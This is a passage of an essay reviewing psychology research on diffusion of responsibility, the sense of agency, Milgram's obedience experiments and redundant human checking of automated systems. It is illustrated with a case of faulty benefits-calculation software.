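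People may judge only roughly whether something is common knowledge. Strictly, no finite number of layers of "I know that you know" amounts to common knowledge, as De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) point out in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. They propose that people combine a limited ability to think through the layers with a sense of whether an event was public. If a manager mentions the odd benefit amounts at a staff meeting, all forty caseworkers will probably treat them as common knowledge, and each can expect somebody else to look into them. If he asks one caseworker about them privately, she has more reason to think it depends on her.

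Thomas and colleagues suggest that people who ask for help by email could use the "cc" and "bcc" fields to similar effect. A manager who wrote to all forty caseworkers in "bcc" might get more of them to check, at least until they found out that the others had been asked too. Asking one of them by name would be more honest and waste less time.

Not knowing whether others have checked also helps explain why people who work one after another can all fail to check. In a volunteer's dilemma with turns, the last player should act if she can see that nobody else has, so the earlier players can safely leave it to her. The engineer's reliance on later checks would be reasonable if the caseworker knew that she was the last person who could catch the error. But she doesn't know this, and she assumes that the people before her have already checked.

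### Choices that seem unlikely to matter

A person's choice is pivotal if it changes the outcome. In the volunteer's dilemma, a caseworker's check is pivotal only if nobody else checks. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied what happens to people's moral choices when those choices are less likely to be pivotal. Falk and Szech (2017) give the details in an earlier working paper with the same title.

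Researchers offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to have healthy mice killed. Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The others were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Each person chose whether to take €10, and if even one did, all eight mice would die. In these groups 58.6% took the money, and every group lost all its mice. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some of them, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

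Falk and Szech explain the difference with a simple model. A person takes the money if it exceeds the moral cost of the deaths multiplied by the chance that her choice decides whether the mice die. Suppose she would need €15 to accept one mouse's death and €40 to accept eight. Alone, she refuses €10. In a group, if she thinks there is only a 10% chance that all the others will refuse, the expected moral cost is 10% of €40, or €4, so she accepts.

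A second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. People who decided alone could give €15 or keep €10, and 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one person keeping €10 would cancel the whole group's donation of €120, 58.3% kept the money. When group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices, the share rose to 72.1%. Almost nobody gave up the money once an earlier member had kept it, and only two of the 30 groups made the donation.

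Falk and Szech also asked people in the groups how likely it was that all the others would make the moral choice. Those who thought it likely, and who therefore thought their own choice mattered, were much less willing to take the money. Of the 17 people in the mouse experiment who expected everyone else in their group to refuse the money, only one took it.

Conformity would also produce this correlation, so it is weaker evidence for pivotality than it looks. People who expected others to spare the mice spared them, just as Hillenbrand's workers volunteered more when they expected others to volunteer. Pivotality predicts only the first pattern. The choices made in turn are better evidence for pivotality. One selfish choice after several generous ones put an end to giving, which we would expect if people gave only when their gift could still make a difference, but not if they were only copying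 one another.

About 18% of the people who thought there was no chance their choice would matter still refused to have the mice killed, so not everyone reasoned from consequences. An organization probably has a few people like this, who check what they sign even when they are sure somebody else has checked it.

The people who took the money in the mouse experiment thought the mice would die whatever they did, whereas a caseworker who misses a check because she relies on her colleagues thinks things will turn out well without her. The participants are more like an engineer who says nothing about a fault because she is sure management will launch the product anyway. The caseworker and the engineer have both concluded that their own choice doesn't matter, but telling the engineer that nobody else has raised the fault won't change her mind. She needs a reason to believe management would listen.

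### Measuring the sense of agency

None of these games measured how responsible anyone felt. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this through the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and their outcomes. Someone who presses a switch and sees a lamp come on normally feels that she turned it on. She may be less sure if the lamp comes on several seconds late or if somebody else was also reaching for the switch.

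In *Social Agency as a continuum*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020) distinguish a judgement of agency from a more basic feeling of agency. Researchers usually measure the judgement by asking people to rate how much control they had. These ratings are easy to collect, but people tend to overestimate their own part in events, and it is hard to divide the credit for something two people did together.

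The most common measure of the sense of agency is temporal binding, the tendency to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. Researchers ask people to estimate the interval and treat a longer estimate as a sign of less agency. *Only giving orders* reports that people give longer estimates when they act on someone else's orders. Studies disagree about how closely binding is related to people's own ratings of their agency, and some have found no relation.

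Agency also differs somewhat from the duty to check, which is the subject of premise 2. People rate their control over something they have already done, whereas a duty to check concerns something they haven't done yet. For example, the caseworker knows she has no control over the software, but she may still feel that she ought to find out why the cleaner's payment is so low.

### The balloon experiment

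In *Losing Control in Social Situations* (2018), Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues designed a game with the same trade-offs as a bystander's choice. Participants watched a balloon inflate towards a pin and could press a button to stop it. They lost between 1 and 30 points if they stopped it, usually fewer when the balloon was bigger, and between 80 and 99 if it burst. The balloon sped up unpredictably, so waiting to lose fewer points was risky.

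In half of the 60 rounds, the participant played alone. In the other half, she saw a second player's picture beside her own and believed that this person could also stop the balloon. She lost nothing if he stopped it, but both would lose points if it burst. The participant had met a stranger who she thought was playing with her, but the second player was really a computer program.

After each round, participants rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had over the number of points they lost. The analysis covered only the rounds in which the participant stopped the balloon herself. A red frame around her picture showed that she had stopped it, so she couldn't have been confused about who acted. Her actual control over the outcome was also the same as when she played alone.

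Even so, the 20 people in the main analysis rated their control 0.54 points lower when the other player was present (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95). The result held when the researchers added 19 people who had played outside the brain scanner. The effect is small, but it fits the idea that the mere possibility of someone else acting weakens people's sense that they caused the outcome.

The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Several regions were more active when another player was present, including the precuneus and the temporo-parietal junction, which are typically active when people think about what others are thinking. Beyer and colleagues propose that participants were trying to predict what the other player would do, which made their own actions harder to choose. People feel less in control of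 actions they found hard to choose.

The brain data support only part of this account. Precuneus activity was higher in rounds where participants reported less control, but this relation was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of regions tested (*p* = 0.068). In a further test, the researchers found no sign that precuneus activity accounted for the other player's effect on the ratings.

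### Shifting the blame

Beyer and colleagues reject the explanation that participants gave lower ratings to shift blame onto their partner. An excuse is most useful after a bad result, so the gap between playing alone and playing with a partner should then have been largest when participants lost the most points. Participants did report less control after worse results, but the gap was about the same however much they lost. The researchers conclude that the other player affects a person's sense of agency while the person is still deciding what to do.

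This is a reasonable argument, but the participants had little to make excuses for. In the rounds analyzed, the participant had always stopped the balloon, so she could lose at most 30 points, or three pence. With 20 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate increase in the gap. The result is weak evidence of what a procurement officer will tell an inquiry after two years of wrong payments.

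Another experiment found an effect that did depend on harm. In *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality*, Hayashida, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) had 19 volunteers press a key, either alone or at the same time as the experimenter. A tone followed, and its pitch indicated whether an absent stranger would lose nothing, 1 yen or 200 yen. The volunteers then estimated the interval between the key press and the tone.

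When the stranger lost little or nothing, it made no difference to participants' estimates whether they had pressed alone or with the experimenter. When the stranger lost 200 yen, participants who pressed alone perceived the interval as about 60 milliseconds shorter than when there was no loss, while those who pressed with the experimenter perceived it as about 39 milliseconds longer. Participants seem to have felt closer to the harm when they caused it alone than when they caused it with the experimenter.

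Nobody could predict the pitch, so this change must have happened after the result was known, which is also when blame-shifting would happen. The change needn't have been deliberate, since few people would think to lie about milliseconds. But the partner was the experimenter, who was in charge of the session, so the participants may have been displacing responsibility onto an authority rather than sharing it with a peer.

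### Gambling alone and in groups

In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022) varied the size of the group making each decision. Their 40 participants chose between pairs of gambles while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which can track changes within milliseconds. In some rounds a participant chose alone. In others she and another player each chose and the computer used one of their choices, or she was one of five players who decided by majority vote. In the remaining rounds another player chose for her, and she only pressed a button the researchers had assigned. Half of all gambles won, whatever anyone chose.

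Participants rated how responsible they felt for the outcome, sometimes before they saw it and sometimes after. Ratings were highest when they chose alone, lower with one partner, lower still in the group of five, and lowest when somebody else chose. All but one of the 40 participants clearly showed this trend. Adding the first partner lowered the ratings much more (0.76 standard deviations) than going from two players to five (0.24).

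These ratings may have been accurate. A participant who chose alone decided which gamble to play every time. With one partner, her choice counted half the time. In a group of five, her vote changed the result only if the other four split two against two, which would happen 37.5% of the time if they chose at random. Her real influence therefore dropped a lot with the first partner and only a little more in the larger group, and her ratings followed the same pattern. In the balloon experiment, by contrast, people felt less control although they had just as much as before.

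The brain recordings followed a similar pattern. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the outcome appeared, the brain's response was strongest when people had chosen alone and weakest when they hadn't chosen at all. An earlier study by Beyer's group, using electrodes on the scalp, had also found a weaker response to outcomes when another player was present. El Zein and colleagues also found some evidence that, before the choice, the signals that prepare the hand to press a button were weaker when people chose with others, but this result depended on the statistical test.

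The ratings also give little support to the idea that people use groups to avoid blame. Participants disowned bad outcomes more when they had chosen alone than when they had partners, the opposite of what El Zein and colleagues had expected. In groups, participants claimed extra credit. When the group had picked the gamble they wanted and it won, they raised their responsibility ratings after seeing the result, and by more than when they played alone. But a bad outcome only meant missing a small bonus, so participants had little to disown.

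Silver and colleagues reviewed studies in which people acted together and found that close cooperation tends to strengthen the sense of agency, as when two people moving a sofa both feel that they are moving it. It tends to weaken when people act near each other with little cooperation and have to keep guessing what the other will do. The engineer, the officer and the caseworker are in that position because they never meet, but a team that tests software together may not be.

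### From feeling to conduct

The feeling can explain missed checks only if it changes what people do. In the balloon experiment it apparently didn't, or at least not for the worse. Participants let about 10 of 30 balloons burst when they played alone and only 6 when they had a partner. The partner stopped about 7, and the participant stopped 17 of the roughly 23 that remained (74%), compared with 66% when playing alone. This comparison is imperfect because the partner may have stopped some of the harder balloons. But people who felt less in control showed no sign of making less effort, and they didn't lose more points on the balloons they stopped.

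The analysis of the ratings also included only rounds in which the participant acted, so it can't show how responsible people feel when they leave the job to somebody else, which is the case that matters most for premise 2. In the gambling experiment, every gamble had the same chance of winning, so a participant who felt less responsible and played less carefully would do no worse.

The weaker brain response to outcomes is a more promising link. El Zein and colleagues point out that people who pay less attention to the results of a shared decision may learn less from them. A caseworker who thinks of the benefit amounts as partly her own work might notice after a few months that weekly-paid claimants keep complaining, while one who thinks of them as the software's work might deal with each complaint and forget it. But a signal lasting a tenth of a second is weak evidence about whether people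 will notice a pattern that takes months to appear, and El Zein and colleagues could not rule out that the signal itself reflected differences in learning.

The money games have the opposite weakness, since they recorded what people did but not how responsible they felt. To connect feelings of responsibility with behavior, researchers would have to give people output that contains errors, tell some of them that a colleague could also check it, and record how responsible they felt, whether they checked and what they found.

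Why caseworkers hold back affects what an agency should do. If they do so because they calculate that somebody else will check, the agency can tell them truthfully that nobody else will. If the presence of others weakens their sense of control, better information may not be enough. Participants in the balloon experiment could see exactly who had stopped the balloon, and they still felt that the result was a little less their own.

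## Obedience and the agentic state

The people in those experiments mostly shared decisions with equals. The caseworker also has superiors, and she may apply the software's figures because they chose the software and told her to use it. That would be displacement of responsibility, and much of the evidence about it goes back to Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s.

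### Milgram's procedure

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram describes an experiment in which forty men aged 20 to 50 volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Each met an experimenter in a gray technician's coat and an accountant working for Milgram who posed as another volunteer. A rigged draw always made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and said that the shocks could be extremely painful but caused "no permanent tissue damage".

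The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words. For each wrong answer, he had to press a switch on a shock generator, going one switch higher each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels that rose from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then "XXX". The learner received no shocks, though the teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts as a sample. At 300 volts, the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer.

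If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the experiment ended.

Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) went to 450 volts. Five stopped at 300 volts, and the other nine stopped by 375. Fourteen Yale psychology students had predicted, on average, that about 1% would reach 450 volts. Milgram later ran a version in which the learner shouted that his heart was bothering him, and *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) reports that 26 of 40 obeyed fully in that version too.

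### What Milgram meant by the agentic state

A decade later, in *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram (1974) argued that the obedient men had stopped seeing themselves as responsible for what they did. He called this the agentic state and contrasted it with autonomy, in which people see themselves as acting on their own. A person enters the agentic state when he recognizes someone as the legitimate authority in a situation and accepts a place under that authority. He then sees himself as carrying out that person's wishes. His conscience still works, but it is now concerned with how well he does the job rather than whether the job is right.

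Two details of Milgram's theory fit office work, even though his experiment used a shock generator. *Obedience to Authority* distinguishes the agentic state from obedience, because a person can be open to direction from an authority without receiving an order. Milgram also noticed that people treat systems made by humans as if no human controlled them. One participant kept repeating "It's got to go on", as though the experiment had a will apart from its designer's. A caseworker who tells the cleaner that the system won't allow a different amount may be thinking of the software the same way.

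Milgram proposed a fair test of the concept of the agentic state, which was whether it tied his various findings together or added nothing to them.

### When somebody else presses the switch

One of Milgram's variations is much closer to divided work than the others. The participant ran the word test while an accomplice of Milgram's, posing as another volunteer, pressed the switches. Of the 40 participants, 37 (92.5%) kept helping up to the final 450 volts, and Milgram reports that they excused themselves by saying that the man at the switch was responsible.

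The engineer who writes the wage rule is in a similar position, since somebody else will send the letters. But the result is weak evidence for the agentic state. The man at the switch was a peer, so a participant who put the responsibility on him was diffusing it, not displacing it onto a superior. Milgram himself explained the result mainly by distance, which makes contributing to a harmful act less of a strain. He added that people who contribute in this way feel doubly absolved, because an authority has approved the act and somebody else has committed it. A participant may also have thought that refusing would change nothing, since the experimenter could easily have found someone else to read out words.

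In this variation, the experimenter made all the decisions and the participants were assistants. *Only giving orders* describes the participants as watching another person carry out their decision, which wrongly suggests that they acted as managers.

A 1974 experiment by Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann comes closer to management. Participants who passed on the experimenter's orders to give shocks were more likely to continue to the maximum than those who carried the orders out. A middle manager who tells forty caseworkers to use the software is also passing on orders. She can displace responsibility onto the director above her, and the caseworkers below her perform the act, so this comparison can't separate the two processes either.

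Premise 4 depends on whether the extra person makes harm more likely overall. Suppose that either person could stop the procedure by refusing, and that the person at the switch continues 65% of the time, as in the basic experiment. If the assistant continues 92.5% of the time, both will continue about 60% of the time (0.65 × 0.925). Adding the assistant would then reduce the harm slightly, even though few assistants refuse. This benefit disappears if having an assistant makes the person at the switch continue about 70% of the time instead of 65%. Milgram's experiment can't show whether this happens, because the man at the switch was following a script.

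### How the setting changes obedience

Milgram ran many other variations. Macmillan's textbook table *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions* lists the rates for several of them, and Milgram's book has the figures for the last two rows below.

| Setting | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| No sound from the learner (pilot study) | 100% |
| Another person presses the switch | 92.5% |
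| Learner pounds on the wall | 65% |
| Office building in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 47.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 0% |

In the variation with fellow teachers, three people divided the work. One read out the words, another said whether each answer was right, and the participant pressed the switches. The other two teachers were working for Milgram. The first quit at 150 volts and the second at 210. Of the 40 participants, 36 defied the experimenter. Milgram offered seven possible reasons, including diffusion of responsibility. The three teachers shared responsibility at first, but it fell on the participant alone as the others withdrew. The colleagues had also shown that a person could refuse without bad consequences. Most of the participants who refused denied that the others had made the difference, much as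 Darley and Latané's students denied that other listeners had influenced them.

When two experimenters gave opposite orders, 18 of 20 participants stopped at the point where the disagreement began. One had already stopped, and the other went one switch further. Nothing the learner did in any variation stopped participants so abruptly. If this holds for offices, an open disagreement between two directors about the wage rule would make caseworkers lose confidence in the benefit figures faster than complaints from a hundred claimants would.

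Haslam and colleagues argue that the agentic state cannot explain obedience rates that range from 0% to 100%, because the variations with low obedience encouraged participants to hand over responsibility just as much as the others did. This argument goes too far for the variation with quarrelling experimenters, which left participants with no clear authority to serve. It works better for the variation with the learner in the same room, where obedience fell to 40% even though the authority was unchanged. Milgram could reply that seeing the victim adds strain, but then the strain explains the change and the agentic state adds little.

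The first row of the table may matter most for software, because the engineer who wrote the wage rule never hears from the cleaner. In the pilot study, everyone continued to the end when the learner made no sound.

### Do obedient people feel less responsible?

The theory of the agentic state implies that people feel less responsible when they obey, and researchers have looked for this drop. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, recount an early attempt in which Milgram asked participants, after the shocks, to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, themselves and the learner. People who had refused to continue gave themselves the largest share. Fully obedient people gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves, although someone who had handed over responsibility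 should have assigned him nearly all of it. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's theory, reply that participants may have felt that the experimenter was responsible while they were giving the shocks, then blamed themselves afterwards.

In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023), an experimenter told participants to drop live flour beetles into an electric coffee grinder and switch it on. A hidden compartment kept the beetles safe, but the participants didn't know that. In the second of two experiments, 71% of those who received a plain demand complied, compared with 37% of those who were reminded that the decision was theirs.

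The demand clearly worked, but it didn't relieve people of responsibility. Participants who complied rated their responsibility near the top of a nine-point scale, and they felt more responsible for killing live beetles than for grinding dead ones or coffee beans. Those who complied with the demand did not feel significantly less responsible than those who complied after being told they were free to choose. Only 33 people complied, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also gave their ratings after the act, so the results don't rule out Grzyb and Dolinski's reply.

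Emilie Caspar, Axel Cleeremans and Patrick Haggard found that participants felt much less responsible when they followed orders. In the first experiment of *Only giving orders*, women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a real and painful electric shock. In one condition, the agent chose the key herself and earned five cents for each shock. In the other, the commander told her which key to press, and both earned the money. Participants rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely as agents, 41% when they followed orders, and 81.5% when they were commanders. A second experiment gave similar figures of 83%, 37% and 90%.

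In both this experiment and the one with the beetles, people seem to have felt responsible roughly to the extent that they had a choice. The agents had agreed to press whichever key the commander named, while the people at the coffee grinder could refuse and often did, which may be why the results appear to conflict. A rating of 41% may therefore accurately describe the agent's part rather than reflect an altered state of mind.

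Caspar and colleagues also used temporal binding, in which a longer time estimate is a sign of less agency. Agents' estimates averaged 487 milliseconds under orders and 437 when they chose freely. Commanders' estimates were about the same whether they gave the orders (477) or only watched (475). By this measure, commanders did not gain the agency that agents lost, though they said they felt highly responsible. Caspar and colleagues suspect that the commanders were reporting what they knew they ought to feel. The time estimates may also reflect who performs an action and have little to do with responsibility.

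The commander in these experiments was another volunteer, who would take orders herself within the hour. Caspar and colleagues conclude that orders can weaken the sense of agency even when the person giving them has no special authority. This would challenge Milgram's view that people had to see the authority as legitimate. However, the experimenter had assigned the roles and was sitting in the corner, so the participants may have been deferring to the experimenter.

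Giving orders did not consistently make people harsher. In the first experiment, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents (about 32 against 29 out of 60). In the second, they chose fewer as commanders (31 against 36). The victims in the second experiment couldn't tell whether the agent or the commander had decided on a shock, and Caspar and colleagues suggest that free agents took advantage of this. The cleaner is in the same position as those victims, because she can't tell from her letter whether a caseworker or the program set the amount.

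Caspar has since written a book that revives Milgram's theory, according to Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*. The book combines experiments of this kind with interviews of people who took part in mass killings in Cambodia and Rwanda, many of whom said they were following orders. They have an even stronger motive to say this than a procurement officer has to say he trusted the vendor.

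### Concern for the learner

Many of Milgram's participants were visibly distressed. They sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the first 40 had fits of nervous laughter. They also paid attention to the learner. An analysis by Dominic Packer, cited by Haslam and colleagues, found that people were especially likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out.

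*Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people try to help the learner even while they shock him. Forty male students read word lists to a computer-generated learner and gave him virtual shocks for his mistakes. The correct answer appeared in capital letters, so anyone might stress it a little. To measure this effect, twenty other men read the same lists with no learner present, and they spoke the correct word about 4 decibels louder than the other words. With the learner there, the difference was about 6 to 7 decibels, which suggests that the students were giving him hints.

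Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues call this a refutation of the agentic state. The comparison is imperfect, because the men in the control group took part later and were about five years older. All the participants also knew that the learner wasn't real, although this makes the hints more striking. A larger problem is that the result counts only against the idea that obedient people stop noticing their victim. Milgram did write that the learner's signals become faint and remote to them, but he also wrote that many participants disapproved of what they were doing and protested while they did it. A person can hope that the learner gets the answer right and still regard the shocks as the experimenter's responsibility. Similarly, a caseworker can be kind to the cleaner on the phone, feel bad about her rent, and still consider the amount to be management's business.

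### Engaged followership

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's participants, who had come to Yale to contribute to science, continued despite their misgivings because they believed in what the experimenter was trying to achieve. In their theory of engaged followership, people follow harmful instructions when they identify with the authority and its cause more than with the victim.

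Responses to the four prods are important evidence about the agentic state, because people in that state should respond well to orders. The first three prods are requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, and only the last, which denies the teacher any choice, is clearly an order. Haslam and colleagues point out that participants almost always refused to continue after hearing it. They had already resisted three prods by then, so they might have refused whatever came next. But in a later study that gave different prods to different people, the order was again the least effective.

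Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority is an order in disguise. They add that the fourth prod broke a promise made at the start that participants could withdraw at any time. The second point fits modern replications, which give such assurances repeatedly. Milgram's account of the original experiment mentions only an assurance that participants could keep their payment whatever happened.

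Direct tests of engaged followership have had mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) asked people online to choose insulting adjectives for groups in 30 photographs. The task began with the Ku Klux Klan and became more unpleasant as it moved towards a family walking in a park. In the first study, people who thought they were helping neuroscience completed an average of 22.8 photographs, while those who thought they were helping social science completed 18.1. The second study also found a difference, but the third did not. Birney and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then, which is possible but is an after-the-fact explanation.

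Grzyb and Dolinski doubt that tasks like this have much to do with Milgram, since the participants harmed nobody and faced no real pressure. They also argue that committed followers shouldn't have needed so much prodding or suffered so much stress. In a study by Reicher and Haslam, experts judged how strongly participants in each of Milgram's variations would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. For the best-known variation, the experts expected people to identify more with the learner, yet about two-thirds of the participants obeyed. This exception is a problem for Reicher and Haslam's account, though it doesn't overturn the overall correlation they found. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite recent research in which people obeyed just as much when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test. If so, devotion to science can't be essential to obedience.

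They find another explanation promising, that people dread confronting the experimenter to his face. In variations where participants could stop without a confrontation, an average of about 11% continued to the end, compared with about 55% in the others. The caseworker might likewise doubt the cleaner's payment but say nothing to avoid contradicting her manager.

### Teachers and examiners

Grzyb and Dolinski based their own experiment on the observation that Milgram's "teachers" only tested the learner and punished his mistakes, without ever teaching him. Someone who had taught him might feel partly responsible for those mistakes and be less willing to punish him.

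Eighty people in Poland took part, half of them women. Forty spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables, and the other forty waited while he studied alone. The participants then tested him and gave what they believed were shocks, starting at 15 volts. For ethical reasons, the experiment ended at 150 volts.

Nine of the 40 who had taught him (22.5%) refused to press all ten switches, compared with four of the 40 examiners (10%). This difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.13), and one of the researchers' statistical tests favored no difference by about seven to one. The teachers did need slightly more urging, with a median of 0.5 prods compared with 0 for examiners, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.025).

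Grzyb and Dolinski take the result as a sign that teaching made people feel more responsible and so less like instruments of the experimenter. But they didn't ask anyone how responsible they felt, and eight minutes of working together may have just made the participants like the learner. They acknowledge that a proper test would include pairs who first did something unrelated together, such as a jigsaw puzzle. The experiment therefore does little to settle the argument about the agentic state, but it suggests that an agency could try having caseworkers help write the wage rule. They might then be quicker to question a strange result than caseworkers who only apply the rule.

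### Trusting the experimenter

Milgram's staff interviewed participants immediately after the experiment, before most had much time to polish their explanations. In *Normalizing trust*, Hollander and Turowetz (2017) studied recordings of these interviews. Many participants said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do the learner serious harm. According to Birney and colleagues, only 11 of 46 said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important. In a summary for Hachette Learning, Hollander and Turowetz explain that participants faced a confusing situation, with one man telling them to continue and another begging them to stop. They say participants dealt with this by treating the situation as normal and acting as if the learner wasn't really being harmed.

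A person who trusts the experimenter believes that there is no serious harm because someone competent has made sure of it, much as the caseworker believes that no agency would put an untested program into use. This differs from the agentic state Milgram described, in which a person believes that the harm is real but that somebody else is responsible for it.

The experimenter gave participants good grounds for this trust. He said at the start that the shocks caused no permanent damage, and if a teacher asked about injuries, he repeated this and told the teacher to go on. He would have given the same answer whatever the truth was, so asking him could not reveal a danger, though it may have felt like a check. The procurement officer made a similar mistake when he accepted the vendor's statement that it had tested the software.

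Participants could have this kind of trust and still believe that the shocks were painful, because a painful shock can be safe, like one from an electric fence. In a survey about a year later, three-quarters of Milgram's participants said they had believed they were giving painful shocks. It is harder to see how someone could remain confident that the shocks were safe after the learner had complained about his heart, screamed and gone silent.

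People who have just given a man 450 volts also have an obvious reason to say they thought he was safe. Milgram suspected that some participants who claimed to have seen through the experiment had thought of this only afterwards, and participants who said they trusted the experimenter may have done the same. In their reply, *A truth that does not always speak its name*, Haslam and Reicher (2018) similarly argue that the interview questions put participants on the defensive, so they had to explain away apparent misconduct and had little occasion to praise science. They also argue that trust in the experimenter comes from shared identity, because people trust those they see as on their side.

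That may be true of the source of the trust, but the two explanations are still different. Suppose the experimenter had admitted that nobody had tested the generator on a human. People who continued because they trusted him should have stopped, while people who thought the responsibility was his could have carried on. Those who believed in the research might have decided the risk was worth taking. We can't tell from interviews alone which of these reasons led Milgram's participants to continue.

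### What this means for the caseworker

Suppose the cleaner rings to say her payment is too low. The caseworker asks her manager, who tells her to use the system's figure.

If she is in an agentic state, she will feel that she has done her duty by following the instruction. She may worry when she learns that nobody has tested the software, but she will wait for someone senior to tell her what to do. If she is an engaged follower, she applies the figure because she believes in what the agency is doing, perhaps because the software gets most payments out faster. She would become less willing if she came to see the project as a way of saving money at claimants' expense, and a blunt order might make her more likely to rebel. If she trusts the agency to have tested the software, the empty test log should be enough to make her check the figure herself. If she already doubts the figure but dreads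 an argument with her manager, the log will only make her feel worse, and she needs a way to report the problem without confronting him.

All this applies only once the cleaner has complained. Before that, the caseworker has little in common with Milgram's participants at Yale. Her manager has told her to use a program but hasn't told her to underpay anyone, and the letters on her screen look normal. Götz and colleagues define obedience as giving in to a demand that conflicts with one's own values, and she feels no such conflict. The engineer and the procurement officer have even less in common with Milgram's participants, because nobody ordered them to leave out a test.

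Most people who use faulty software are in this position. They don't need to displace responsibility for a harm they have never noticed, and trust explains their conduct more simply. Milgram's theory could still apply to them in a weaker sense, since he allowed that people can be in the agentic state without receiving an order. But his experiments measured refusals, and a caseworker who sees nothing wrong has no reason to refuse. The experiments are more useful for understanding what happens after someone has found the error and a superior tells the staff to keep sending the letters.

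## Two people checking one automated system

Organizations sometimes assign two people to look for errors before anyone complains. If premise 3 is right, each will check less carefully because the other is also checking. If premise 4 is also right, the agency in the benefits case would do better with one checker than with two. Psychologists have tested this fairly directly by asking people to check an automated system or inspect a series of images, telling some of them that a partner is doing the same, and recording what everyone checks and finds.

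### Social loafing

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, describes a rope-pulling experiment that Ringelmann published in 1913. Groups of two fell 7% short of their members' combined strength, groups of three 15% short, and groups of eight 51% short. In 1974, Ingham and colleagues found that people also pulled less hard when they were alone but believed others were pulling with them, so the loss was not just due to group members pulling at different moments.

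Loafing concerns effort, so it doesn't show that anyone feels less responsible. People might slacken because nobody can tell how hard they are working, or because they think the others can manage without them. Both reasons seem to matter, since people loaf less when others can identify and judge their contribution, and when the task matters to them or they can add something their partners can't. To explain this, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams propose that people in a group work hard if they expect their effort to affect a result they value. Their proposal is close to the idea of pivotality, and it also explains why people sometimes work harder than they would alone to make up for a weak partner, which psychologists call social compensation.

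Having two people check the same output can encourage loafing, because they duplicate each other's work and, when one reports no faults, it is hard to tell whether she looked carefully.

### The arithmetic of a second checker

Human redundancy means having two or more people do the same check so that one catches what another misses. Cymek (2024) calculates in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that if one person catches 70% of faults, two equally good people working independently would catch 91%, and three would catch 97.3%.

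Now suppose that having a partner makes people less careful. A lone checker catches a share *d* of the faults, but each member of a pair catches only a share *q*. The pair misses (1 − *q*)² of the faults, so it beats the lone checker if

(1 − *q*)² < 1 − *d*

Taking square roots and rearranging gives

*q* > 1 − √(1 − *d*)

If *d* is 70%, each partner must catch more than about 45%, so individual performance can fall by about a third before the second person adds no benefit.

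| A lone checker catches | Two at full effort catch | Each partner must catch more than | Individual loss that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 23% | 44% |
| 70% | 91% | 45% | 35% |
| 90% | 99% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 90% | 9% |

A second checker is therefore more likely to help when faults are hard to find. If one careful person would find nearly all of them, even a little loafing can cancel the benefit.

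Adding still more people can reduce overall reliability. The political scientist Scott Sagan considered what would happen if each additional person lowered everyone's reliability by about 15%. Suppose a lone operator is 90% reliable and each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by 15 percentage points. Two operators together would be 93.8% reliable, three 93.6%, four 90.8% and five 83.2%.

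All these figures assume that the checkers miss different faults. Suppose instead that 20 faults in every 100 are invisible to anyone with the checkers' training and information. A person who catches 70 faults is then catching 70 of the 80 visible ones. A second person just as good would raise the total to about 79, not 91. The break-even point would rise from 45% to about 52%.

In the benefits case, a second engineer who worked from the agency's specification could carefully confirm that the program multiplies weekly wages by five, but she would be checking it against the same mistaken rule. Someone who started from the cleaner's payslips and the text of the law would be much more useful, even if she were less thorough.

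### Watching the same system together

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. A computer aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. During the flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

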